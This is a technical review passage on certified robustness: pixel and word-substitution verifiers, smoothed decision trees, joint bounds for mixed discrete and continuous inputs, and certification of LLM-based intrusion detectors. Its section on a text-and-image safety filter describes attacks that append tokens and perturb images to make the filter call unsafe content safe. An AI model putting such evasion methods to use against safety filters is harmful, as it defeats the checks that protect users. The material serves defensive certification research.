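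Both verifiers let every pixel in a block change at once, though the attacker can change only r of them. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) count only the r most damaging changes. Suppose six pixels can reduce the correct label's lead by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Together they could overturn a lead of 1.2, but if r is 2, the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.9. Even with this improvement, the calculation often fails on a whole image when only one pixel can change, so the verifier still has to divide the image into blocks of at most 200 pixels.

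*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a different way to divide the problem, based on which pixels an attack must include. In a 784-pixel image, for example, proving that no five-pixel attack can succeed if it includes pixels 1 and 3 rules out 79 million sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, the verifier splits the problem into 782 smaller ones, each adding a different third pixel to the pair, and tries those. It can also use covering designs, and it tests samples to decide where to start.

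They tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, nearly all of which classify MNIST images or small pictures of clothing. Each case in the table pairs an image with a network that classifies it correctly. The table excludes cases with a known attack within the budget.

| Pixels changed | Cases | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 |

At five pixels, CoVerD verified 100 of the 740 cases, and a version with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's improvement verified 375. Successful FocusBranch proofs averaged 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. The time limit was 30 minutes per case, but CoVerD's own tests allowed five hours, so a longer limit might narrow the gap.

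On the largest network, which had 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images with three changed pixels, taking about 13 minutes per image on average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification remains hard for large networks. They also note that repeated runs can verify slightly different sets of borderline cases, because the choice of starting point depends on measured running times.

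### Interval bounds for word substitutions

A review with 50 replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 8 × 10^38 versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) checks them all with one calculation, called interval bound propagation. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number among the permitted words, then passes these ranges through the network to the final score. Each layer computes two bounds instead of one value, so the check takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs, however many versions the text has.

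Interval bounds can be loose because they ignore how the numbers vary together. Suppose three synonyms have the values (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.7), and the network adds the two numbers. The sum is 1.1 for every synonym, but the intervals allow anything from 0.9 to 1.3. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its worst-case bound low, which makes the bounds much tighter.

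*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) represents the permitted substitutions as a simplex, a tighter shape that contains the weighted averages of the permitted words' values. In the example, every average also adds up to 1.1, so a bound over the simplex is exact for this sum. The method still uses intervals for the later layers. Huang and colleagues apply it to changed characters as well as synonyms, and report that their trained classifiers remain about as accurate as before on ordinary text.

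Depth limits both methods. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports good results for interval bounds with shallow networks but none for BERT, a much deeper language model, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth. Interval methods are also hard to apply to models that read pieces of words, because a synonym may split into a different number of pieces and shift everything after it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) states that they don't apply to these models or to models that read characters, but Huang and colleagues have applied them to characters.

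### Exact answers for decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. For smoothed trees, Lee and colleagues give an exact method that doesn't need noisy samples or a list of attacks. It requires binary features and labels, and the tree can use each feature at most once.

The vote is calculated from the leaves upwards. At each question, a noisy copy follows the same branch as the input with probability α, and the other branch otherwise. The vote at that question is therefore α times the vote on the input's branch plus (1 − α) times the vote on the other.

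For example, a tree might first test feature 1. If the value is 1, it tests feature 2, where the leaves give label A a probability of 0.95 for a 1 and 0.60 for a 0. Otherwise it tests feature 3, where the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.30. If all three features of the input are 1 and α is 0.8, the vote is 0.88 at the feature 2 test and 0.70 at the feature 3 test, so for the whole tree it is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.844.

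| Features the attacker flips | Vote for A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.844 |
| 1 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.784 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.694 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.496 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.616 |

The tree withstands any single flip but not every pair of flips. The worst-case bound based only on the clean vote would certify nothing, because it would allow the vote to fall to 0.376 after one flip. The table also shows why a defender can't simulate the attacker by picking the most damaging flip each time. Flipping feature 2 does the most damage of any single flip, but the only successful pair doesn't include it.

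For large trees, Lee and colleagues find the worst attack by dynamic programming. At each question, they consider every way to divide the budget between the two branches, once with the question's own feature flipped and once without. They keep the lowest vote for each budget and pass it upwards. Since each feature appears only once, flips in one branch can't affect the other. (The printed pseudocode starts at a budget of one and never fills in the entries for a budget of zero, which should hold the unattacked votes.)

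They applied this to 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 bits that record which chemical structures are present. The trees were up to ten questions deep, so each contained at most 1,023 questions. For a budget of two flips, the method compares eight combinations at each question, or at most about 8,000 per tree, whereas there are 524,801 ways to flip up to two of the 1,024 bits. On average, the exact worst-case vote differed from the black-box bound by 0.358 for one flip and 0.402 for two.

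### What smoothing can do that direct checking can't

Smoothing uses only the base classifier's outputs, and its worst-case bound doesn't depend on the number of attackable features, so it can certify far larger networks and images than these verifiers can. Lee and colleagues certified ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, against a change to any one of 150,528 colour values for 53.8% of test images, and against changes to any seven for 17.6%. Checking every possible change to a single value would take 38 million runs per image, while smoothing takes 100,000, one for each noisy copy.

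Smoothing can also make a fragile classifier more robust. Suppose the base classifier assigns label A to every version of the window except the one in which only pixel 1 has changed. Direct checking correctly shows that one flip defeats it. At a flip probability of 0.3, however, that version makes up at most 0.7^17, or about 0.2%, of any vote, so the smoothed classifier returns A for all 131,072 versions. The molecule trees showed a similar effect. One flip was always enough to push an ordinary tree's prediction all the way to the wrong label, while the smoothed trees were consistently more robust.

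This repair adds computation to every prediction. Deng and colleagues object that smoothing and ablation require many runs of the classifier per prediction, whereas a directly verified classifier still needs only one. Noise can also reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a comparison in which SAFER's synonym noise gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

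Training is another way to make a fragile classifier more robust. Deng and colleagues tested one MNIST network before and after further training on few-pixel attacks. The number of images they could verify rose from 47 to 61 out of 100 for five-pixel attacks, and from 13 to 29 for six-pixel attacks.

Even so, the best result at six pixels for any of their networks was 55 images verified out of 100, while Levine and Feizi's ablation certified at least eight pixels for half of the MNIST test set. A faster verifier could close only part of this gap, because attacks of up to six pixels were already known for 32 of the 94 images that the best network classified correctly. Those images cannot be verified at six pixels without changing the classifier.

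## How to certify inputs that mix continuous and discrete features

It is impossible to list every attack when the attacker can move a feature to any value in a range. For example, a loan applicant might misstate their occupation, a categorical feature, and also change their reported income by some amount. A single bit can record that the occupation changed, but the size of the income change needs more than a bit. This problem doesn't arise when the data are continuous but the attack is discrete. The bit-string mapping still covers a colour photograph, for instance, if the attacker can only switch pixels to preset colours.

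A defender could certify the continuous and discrete features separately, treat all features as continuous, count changed features of either type, or derive a single bound for both types. Certifying them separately is the simplest option, but it does not guarantee robustness against an attack that changes both types at once.

### Two certificates that do not combine

Take an input with one bit and one real-valued feature. The noise flips the bit with probability 0.3 and adds a normal variable with standard deviation 1 to the feature. Suppose the clean vote p_A is 0.85. If the attacker flips the bit, the linear program for discrete noise guarantees a vote of at least 0.65. If the attacker instead shifts the feature by 0.9, the Gaussian formula guarantees at least Φ(1.04 − 0.9), or about 0.55. Both bounds are above one half, so the smoothed classifier withstands either change.

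A classifier that withstands attacks on the discrete and continuous features separately may not withstand both at once. Suppose an attacker can flip a bit and shift a continuous feature upwards. Suppose also that the base classifier answers A only if the feature is less than 2.01 above its clean value when the bit is unchanged, or less than 0.13 above it when the bit is flipped.

| Attack | Vote for A with this base classifier | Lowest vote for any classifier with p_A = 0.85 |
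|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| flip the bit | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| shift the feature by 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| both | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Separate certificates for the continuous and discrete features can both be correct, yet the label can still change when an attacker alters both kinds of feature. Each proof assumes that the other features are unchanged, but both attacks reduce the same limited vote margin on the clean input.

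Separate certificates for the image and the text often come from two different smoothed classifiers, one with noise only on the image and the other with noise only on the text. Neither certificate applies to a single system that faces both attacks.

Delattre and colleagues argue that, in general, the worst case for a joint attack does not split into a worst case for each part. Their counterexample uses a discrete part with two possible values, whose likelihood ratios are 1 and a much larger number M. No real noise can produce that pair, because likelihood ratios must average to 1 over the clean copies. But their conclusion is still right, as the example of the bit and the shifted feature shows.

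### One bound for both parts

Delattre and colleagues derive their joint bound by applying the usual worst-case argument to the whole noisy copy. Let r be the length of the continuous shift and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

1. Add independent noise to the two parts: discrete noise, such as bit flips or random replacement, to the discrete part, and Gaussian noise to the continuous part. Estimate p_A from copies that contain both kinds of noise.
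2. Multiply the likelihood ratios. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio for a whole copy is the ratio γ(z) for its discrete part z times the ratio for its continuous part.
3. Find one threshold. The least robust classifier answers A whenever the combined ratio is at most some number t. For each discrete value z, this means answering A if the continuous part lies less than c(z) standard deviations from its clean value in the direction of the attack, where

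 c(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) ln(t/γ(z)).

 With p(z) for the probability of z around the clean input, the correct t is the one that gives this classifier the known clean vote:

 Σ p(z) Φ(c(z)) = p_A.

 The left side rises steadily with t, so a computer can find t by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
4. Compute the vote after the attack. With p̃(z) for the probability of z around the attacked input, it is

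 Σ p̃(z) Φ(c(z) − r/σ).

5. Repeat the calculation for every discrete attack within the budget and keep the lowest result. For the continuous part, it is enough to check the largest permitted shift, because Delattre and colleagues prove that the bound never rises as the shift grows.

In the example, the discrete ratio is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 when the copy has the clean bit and 2.33 when it has the flipped one. The threshold is t = 1.75, which gives cut-offs of 2.01 and 0.13 respectively, the same as those of the classifier in the table.

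| Bit in the copy | Probability around clean input | Share labelled A | Probability around attacked input | Share labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean value | 0.7 | 0.978 | 0.3 | 0.867 |
| flipped value | 0.3 | 0.552 | 0.7 | 0.221 |

The clean vote is 0.7 × 0.978 + 0.3 × 0.552 = 0.85, and the vote after the attack is 0.3 × 0.867 + 0.7 × 0.221 = 0.41. Since the worst-case classifier exists, no method that uses only p_A and the noise can guarantee a higher vote after the attack.

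When the continuous shift is non-zero, ties between likelihood ratios have probability zero, so the cut-off t is enough. With discrete noise alone, a group of copies can tie at the cut-off and may have to be split. As the shift shrinks to zero or σ grows large, the bound approaches the ordinary discrete bound. If the discrete part doesn't change, every γ(z) is 1 and the bound is the ordinary Gaussian one.

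The calculation remains short even for long texts. With random token replacement, one calculation covers every attack that changes d tokens, because all of them have the same worst case. (One description of the procedure in the paper's appendix reverses the last comparison, so that it would accept shifts for which the vote is at or below the required threshold. The main text has it the right way round.)

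### What simpler valid bounds give up

A defender can combine the two single-part bounds by applying them one after the other. Suppose p_A is 0.95 and the attacker flips the bit and shifts the feature by 0.5. The discrete bound guarantees a vote of at least 0.883 around the input with only the bit flipped. The defender can then apply the Gaussian bound from that input, which guarantees at least 0.755 after the shift. This is valid because each step starts from a guaranteed vote around an actual input. In the opposite order, the guarantee is 0.874 after the shift and 0.706 after the flip. The joint bound guarantees 0.776, which is higher than the final guarantee from either order.

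The sequence is looser because its two steps assume different worst-case classifiers, and a single base classifier generally cannot be the least robust one for both the flip and the subsequent shift. Both orders are valid, so the defender can use whichever gives the higher guarantee.

It is also valid to treat the bit as continuous and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.95, which gives the same copies and p_A after rounding. A flip moves the bit by 1. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, a flip and a shift of 0.5 together have a length of 1.16, so the vote must exceed Φ(1.16). The table compares the clean vote each method requires for this attack.

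| Method | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|
| Joint bound | 0.842 |
| Discrete bound, then Gaussian bound | 0.868 |
| Everything as continuous | 0.877 |
| Gaussian bound, then discrete bound | 0.902 |

Separate certificates would require a clean vote of only 0.786 for the flip and 0.691 for the shift. An input with a clean vote of 0.80 would pass both but would not be safe from the combined attack.

For one flip and a small shift, applying the bounds in sequence loses less than three percentage points of clean vote. The loss can be much larger in other cases. In the earlier example, with p_A = 0.85 and a shift of 0.9, the better order gives a lower bound of 0.30, compared with 0.41 for the joint bound.

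### Counting changed elements

Another option is to limit how many elements change but not how much each one changes. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that take several kinds of input at once, such as a camera image and a depth image from a laser scanner. An element can be a pixel, a 3D point, a video frame or an audio frame. The attacker may change up to r_1 elements of one input, r_2 of another and so on, each to any value.

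The defence is ablation with a separate quota for each kind of input: each copy keeps k_i of the n_i elements of input i. The probability that a copy contains no changed element is the product, over all the inputs, of

C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i).

If ρ is the product, the runner-up test for ablation requires a lead of at least 2(1 − ρ) against an attack that modifies elements, apart from a tiny rounding correction.

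For a clip with 100 video frames and 100 audio frames, where each copy keeps 10 of each, ρ is 0.655 if the attacker can modify two frames of each kind, and the lead must be at least 0.69. Wang and colleagues also cover attackers who add or remove elements, which is possible for video and sound but not for an image of fixed size. Their theorem requires a lead of 0.51 to certify against adding two frames of each kind, and 0.35 against deleting two of each. Deletion is easier to certify because every sample from the shortened clip could also have come from the original.

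The separate quotas let the defender keep more of an input that the attacker can change only slightly and less of one that the attacker can change more. Ordinary ablation treats all elements as one pool, so to cover two changed audio frames and two changed video frames, it must allow four changes anywhere, including four to the audio. Wang and colleagues report that their method gives better guarantees than ordinary ablation on emotion recognition from video and on road segmentation, where the model labels each pixel as road or not.

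Road segmentation needs one certificate per pixel. Dividing the permitted risk of error equally among thousands of pixels would make each test very strict. Wang and colleagues instead adapt the Holm–Bonferroni method, a standard statistical procedure, to certify pixels with clear votes and abstain on ambiguous ones. This keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image within the permitted risk.

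Counting changed elements works well against an attacker who replaces a few elements completely. It fails against one who changes everything slightly, because darkening a photograph by 1% changes every pixel. Hierarchical smoothing, described earlier, limits both the number of changed entities and the size of the change, but it also assumes that most entities stay untouched. The joint bound covers a small change to the entire continuous part together with a few changes to the discrete part.

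### Census records

Delattre and colleagues first tested the joint bound on Adult, a standard dataset of census records with numerical fields, such as age, and categorical ones, such as occupation. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their base classifier was a linear support vector machine. The attacker could change d categorical fields and shift the numerical fields by a Euclidean distance ε, measured after each numerical field was scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

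With no categorical changes, certified accuracy was still above 30% at a shift of 1.9, which is almost two standard deviations if the attacker puts it all into one field. With two categorical changes, the method certified nothing beyond a shift of 0.75. The paper describes the experiment as a sanity check, and the results show the expected tradeoff between the two budgets.

The noise settings for this test are unclear. The paper's defaults elsewhere are 10,000 noisy copies, a 1% risk of error and a replacement probability of 0.25. With those settings, certifying a majority vote against changes to two fields with 16 possible values each would require the predicted class to get more than 0.9997 of the vote on the clean input, but even 10,000 unanimous copies establish a share of only 0.9995. The certificate for Adult must cover an attack that changes both education, which has 16 values, and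 native country, which has more. The researchers presumably used stronger noise or encoded the categories in a way that made changes easier to certify.

### A filter for text and images

The main experiment uses the safety filter with appended tokens. The base classifier is LLaVA-Guard, a model that takes a written policy, a text and an image, and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". The attacker can append up to d tokens to the text and also change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

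Delattre and colleagues chose cases in which neither the image nor the caption is unsafe alone. They started from Hateful Memes, a dataset of images with captions, and removed captions that the filter considered unsafe. They then erased the writing from the images with an image editor, checked that the images alone were safe, and kept the 400 pairs that the filter judged unsafe. In one, the caption is "Look how many people love you", which is offensive only with its picture. Certifying the verdicts on the caption and the picture separately would be useless here, since both are "Safe".

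For the averages below, they used 100 examples for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate.

| Noise | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both, with the joint bound | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the last row is measured with one appended token, so the two numbers in that row do not form a single guarantee. In a related test with the same average text budget, the average image radius at each example's largest text budget was 3.21. The joint method's guarantees are therefore only slightly weaker than those of either single-part method, and it covers attacks that neither of them covers.

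The size of these budgets depends heavily on the filter's low threshold for answering "Unsafe", which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the noisy copies instead of one half. For image noise alone, the certified radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(4.6 × 10⁻⁵)),

and the second term adds 3.91σ to the radius that a majority vote would give. The matching text budgets suggest that the averages in the table use σ = 1. On that reading, 3.91 of the average image radius of 3.99 comes from the threshold.

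Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, which is true in the sense that the filter blocks a prompt on very little evidence. But the threshold also makes the certificate easier to obtain, since four unsafe copies out of 10,000 are enough to establish at 99% confidence that the vote is above it. The drawback is that the filter blocks a harmless prompt if even one in about 20,000 of its copies looks unsafe. The researchers checked that noise on the image did not by itself produce unsafe verdicts, but they give no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts under the full noise, so it's hard to tell whether the filter would be usable.

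Even with this threshold, the method can certify robustness to only a few appended tokens. When each token is replaced with probability 0.25, a copy loses all of five appended tokens with probability 0.001, and all of six with probability 0.0002. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, a share of up to 0.0005 of all possible copies could still get a different one, so 10,000 copies can certify five tokens but not six. In the experiments, certified accuracy was close to zero for five or more tokens. With three tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.

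Stronger text noise increases the average text budget but reduces the share of examples certified. Raising the replacement probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average budget from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens and reduced the certified share from 82% to 59%. When the noise replaced every token in the suffix, the average rose to 8.00, apparently the largest budget tested, and the certified share fell to 41%. All the shares in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, so the sample was probably very small.

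Certified budgets were similar on MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark for models that read text and images. Of 1,680 samples, only 7.5% were unsafe purely because of the combination of text and image. For those, the certified budgets averaged 3.62 tokens for the text and a radius of 3.37 for the image.

### What the filter costs, and how far the tests go

Certifying one example with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Almost all of this time was spent running the base model, since the joint calculation takes less than a second. Better batching reduced the time by about 30%. A faster variant took 44 seconds, but it lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

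Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 examples. Their attack alternates between improving the appended tokens and the image to raise the share of noisy copies that the filter classifies as safe. This share reached 74% at the certified budgets. Tripling the image radius raised it only to 77%, while allowing four more tokens raised it to 90%. The share would have to exceed 99.995% to break the certificate.

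The paper at one point defines the 74% as the share of attacks that crossed the decision threshold. Most attacks would then have violated a proven guarantee, so the number is presumably the average share of copies judged safe. The test is also too coarse to detect a violation. Each estimate used 1,000 copies, and at the threshold a sample of that size contains an unsafe copy less than 5% of the time. Some individual examples could also have almost no unsafe votes even though the average is 74%. The result gives some indication of how hard the filter is to attack, but it doesn't test whether the certificate holds.

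A further comparison on about 100 examples replaced the noise with MMCert-style ablation, which keeps only some of the tokens and image patches. Keeping half of each reduced the average unsafe vote from 1.00 to 0.12, and keeping a fifth reduced it to 0.056. When the meaning depends on a particular word and a particular part of the picture, a copy that lacks either one usually looks harmless.

They report that no example remained above the certification threshold. That threshold cannot be the joint method's 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, since votes below that could not average 0.12. They probably used one half, which makes the comparison unfair to ablation. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning for added elements, an example that starts with a vote of 0.12 when half the tokens are kept would still have a vote of at least 0.0037 after five tokens are appended, about 80 times the joint method's threshold.

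Ablation does fail on the image side, whichever threshold applies. If a copy keeps half of the patches, modifying one patch can remove half of the vote, but the average example can lose only 0.12. Keeping fewer patches doesn't help, because the average vote stays below the share of patches kept at every setting tested. The comparison therefore supports the joint method for attacks on both parts, but it doesn't support the claim that ablation certifies nothing in this task.

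### Binary flags in network traffic

Network traffic also mixes the two kinds of change. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who can disguise a flow of packets by padding or delaying them, which changes numerical values, and by inserting dummy packets, which changes the sequence. They present a certified defence for this setting and state that it works with different model architectures and flow representations. Delattre and colleagues describe its method as ad hoc and based on composed kernels. A kernel is the rule that generates the noisy copies, and composing kernels means applying one kind of noise after another. The published materials, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), include traffic samples from the CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23 datasets.

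Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, treats all features as continuous instead. The base classifier is a language model that takes a description of a network flow and classifies the flow as an attack or benign. Li adds Gaussian noise to the features that a remote attacker can set directly. These include packet sizes and counts, but also TCP flags, which are single bits in a packet's header used for purposes such as opening or closing a connection. In one dataset, five of the 14 attackable features are TCP flags.

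Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, meaning that the true discrete robustness is at least as strong as certified. The main results use radii of 0.05 to 0.15, but a flag scaled to 0 or 1 must change by more than 0.5 to round to its other value, so an attacker within those radii cannot flip it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a real attacker can only flip a flag, not set it to 0.15. A flip changes the feature by 1, which puts the attack outside the certificate. The proof therefore covers only attacks that leave the flags unchanged.

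Suppose the base classifier rounds a single flag and outputs "attack" if the result is 1. With σ = 0.25, noise pushes a flag of 1 below 0.5 in only 2.3% of copies, so the clean vote is 0.977 and the exact Gaussian radius is 0.5. A typical sample of 200 copies would certify a radius of about 0.35, well above the radii Li reports on, even though the attacker can reverse the output by flipping one bit.

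Even if all the copies agreed, the certified radius would be too small to cover a flipped flag. Li uses 200 copies and a risk of 0.001, so full agreement gives a lower bound of 0.966 on the vote. At σ = 0.25, the maximum radius for any flow is therefore 0.25 × 1.83, or about 0.46. At σ = 0.5 the maximum is 0.91, which is still not enough.

At σ = 1, the maximum radius is 1.83, and the median flow reaches it in one combination of model and dataset. If flags are scaled to 0 and 1, this radius covers up to three flips, which have a combined length of √3, or 1.73. But Li also reports scaling features with a standard tool that divides each by its standard deviation. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so after this scaling a flip moves it by at least 2, which is more than any radius in the paper. If only 1% of flows have the flag, a flip moves it by about 10.

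Categorical features raise a similar problem. Li numbers the three possible protocols in one dataset and scales them so that neighbours are 0.5 apart, which again exceeds the maximum radius at σ = 0.25. The same dataset has 66 types of service, spaced about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.15 covers a change to any of the nine nearest types on either side but not to types further away in the list, even though the order doesn't matter to an attacker. Li's argument that rounding hardly matters is much more convincing for packet counts and other features with many small steps.

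The Gaussian theorem remains valid. It covers changes to the numerical features if the attacker leaves the flags unchanged, and it covers changes between categories only when their assigned numbers are close. Li acknowledges that a fully rigorous certificate for mixed features would need discrete noise, and leaves it to future work.

The joint bound of Delattre and colleagues provides such a certificate. Suppose the defender flips each flag with probability 0.3 and keeps the Gaussian noise of 0.25 on the numerical features. If all 200 copies agree, the lower bound of 0.966 certifies one flipped flag together with a shift of 0.41 in the numerical features. Applying the discrete and Gaussian bounds in sequence would certify a shift of only 0.35. With no numerical changes, the same vote would certify up to four flipped flags. The copies might not agree, however, because the language model would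 have to recognise attacks with about a third of the flags wrong.

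## Whether confining the noise to attackable features helps

At a given noise level, confining the noise helps only if it raises the clean vote, and only experiments can show whether it does. Li's preprint on network traffic, the source of the previous section's flag example, tests this in the most detail. Its method, traffic-aware randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise only to features that a remote attacker can set.

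### Sorting traffic features by who controls them

The choice of features comes from a companion paper on attacks, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026), which sorts the features of a network flow into three groups. The attacker's own machine determines the directly controllable features, such as the number of packets it sends. Indirectly controllable features are statistics such as connection rates, which an attacker can shift only by behaving differently for some time. Uncontrollable features, such as the number of bytes a server sends back, depend on the remote machine, the network or the monitoring system.

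The attacker directly controls the delays between its own packets, but has only indirect control over a statistic that mixes the timing of both directions. The certificate assumes that the attacker changes only the features it controls directly.

| Dataset | Classes | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable | Flows tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 160 |
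| HIKARI-2021 | 3 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 120 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 5 | 27 | 32 | 24 | 168 |

The base classifiers are LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, language models with eight billion parameters each. Li fine-tuned them to read a description of a flow and name its class. The training data included each original flow and two copies with noise on the directly controllable features. To certify a flow, Li used 20 noisy copies to pick the label and 200 more to measure how often the classifier chose that label.

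Unless stated otherwise, the results below give certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 with σ = 0.25, which requires about 140 of the 200 copies to agree. These certificates don't cover a flipped flag, but they show how the vote depends on where the noise is added.

Confining the noise achieved little without the noisy training copies. Models fine-tuned only on clean flows reached 21% and 14% on CIC-IDS-2018, and 33% and 57% on HIKARI-2021. Li tested 40 flows from each class, so a classifier that gave every flow the same label would score 25% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 33% on HIKARI-2021.

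### Confined noise against noise on every feature

Li compared confined noise with noise on every feature, first using the same models for both and then using separate models fine-tuned with noise on every feature.

| Dataset | Model | Confined noise | Noise everywhere, same model | Noise everywhere, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 68% | 22% | 64% |
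| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | 10% | 9% | 60% |

The largest gap in favour of confined noise is 72 points, for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018. Most of it comes from a drop in abstentions, from 68% of flows to 8%. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3's abstentions fell only from 15% to 3%, so most of its gain came from flows that had received a wrong label or too small a radius.

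This comparison favours confined noise because the models were trained without noise on the other features. Li acknowledges that this mismatch accounts for most of the 72-point advantage. With matched training, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks to 19 points for LLaMA3 and 4 for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 does better with noise on all 82 features, and the certificate then covers changes to all of them. Across the six rows, noise on all features averages 74% and confined noise 57%.

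The low scores on RT-IoT2022 largely explain that average. With four noisy copies of each training flow instead of two, confined noise rose to 76% and 69% there, compared with 58% and 52% for noise everywhere. The six-row averages became 78% for confined noise and 70% for noise everywhere. But the same change lowered LLaMA3's score with confined noise on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. The number of training copies can therefore matter about as much as where the noise goes. If each method uses whichever number worked better in each row, confined noise averages 80.5% and noise everywhere 75%, although choosing the number on the test flows inflates both averages.

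With only 160 test flows, a 4-point difference is within sampling error. The 19-point difference probably isn't, but Li fine-tuned each model only once per setting, so we don't know how much a second run would change it.

It is also unclear what the matched column measures. Li first says the models were certified with noise on every feature, but later says the noise was on the controllable features only. The results fit the later description. With four training copies, the column averages 70.2%, close to the 70.0% that a later experiment reports for confined noise on models trained the same way. If the later description is right, the 4 to 19 points show the effect of changing the training noise, and the paper contains no matched test of noise everywhere. If the first is right, removing noise from the fixed features brought no average gain to models trained with noise everywhere.

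Li also trained two classifiers that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, without any noise, so the question of matching doesn't arise for them. On RT-IoT2022, XGBoost scored 74% with confined noise and 3% with noise on every feature, while LightGBM scored 67% and 18%. On CIC-IDS-2018, confining the noise raised LightGBM's score from 17% to 37% but lowered XGBoost's from 73% to 53%. On HIKARI-2021, both models did slightly better with noise on every feature. Confining the noise therefore helped in three of the six cases.

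When Li added a little noise (σ = 0.05) to the fixed features and kept σ = 0.25 on the controllable ones, certified accuracy changed by at most two points in each of the six language-model tests. The added noise gives some protection if the defender has wrongly classed a feature as fixed. If all 200 noisy copies of an input get the same label, the certificate would cover a shift of up to about 0.09 in that feature alone.

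### Random sets of features

Confined noise might help only because it touches fewer features. To test this, Li replaced the controllable features with random sets of the same size. On CIC-IDS-2018, the models trained on confined noise did better with the controllable set than with ten random sets, by an average of 26 points for LLaMA3 and 30 for Qwen3. But this test has the same mismatch as before, because a random set includes features that had no noise during training.

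On RT-IoT2022, random sets did much better despite the mismatch. One gave 70% for LLaMA3 and 57% for Qwen3, compared with 4% and 10% for the controllable set. After the default training, noise on the features an attacker controls destabilized these models far more than noise on most of the others.

Li then repeated the test with the models trained with noise on every feature. Random sets averaged 72.0% and the controllable set 70.0%. Some individual differences were larger, with the controllable set 13 points ahead for Qwen3 on CIC-IDS-2018 and random sets 20 points ahead for LLaMA3 on RT-IoT2022.

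On average, certified accuracy depended much more on whether the training noise matched the test noise than on which features received noise. The number of noised features may also matter, but that was not tested here because every set was the same size as the controllable one.

But a random set is no use as a defence. On CIC-IDS-2018 it contains, on average, about 8 of the 14 controllable features, and the certificate fails if the attacker changes any of the rest. The defender therefore has to add noise to the attackable features, even when noise does the most damage there, as on RT-IoT2022.

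### Noise on a suffix and noise on the whole text

The advantage of clean fixed features is much clearer in text. Delattre and colleagues measured the accuracy of their safety filter for text and images when random tokens replaced part of the prompt. They applied this noise either only to the positions where an attacker might append tokens or to the whole text. These are the results without image noise.

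| Chance of replacing each token | Accuracy, suffix noise only | Accuracy, whole-text noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 94.9% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 3.8% |

The percentages in the two columns match samples of 233 and 210 examples, so the columns may not cover the same prompts, but that could hardly explain a gap of 62 points at the 25% rate. In a clean prompt, the suffix positions contain only padding, so replacing it destroys no information. But the controllable features of a network flow, such as its port and packet counts, can help identify its class, so noise on them hurts classification even when everything else stays clean.

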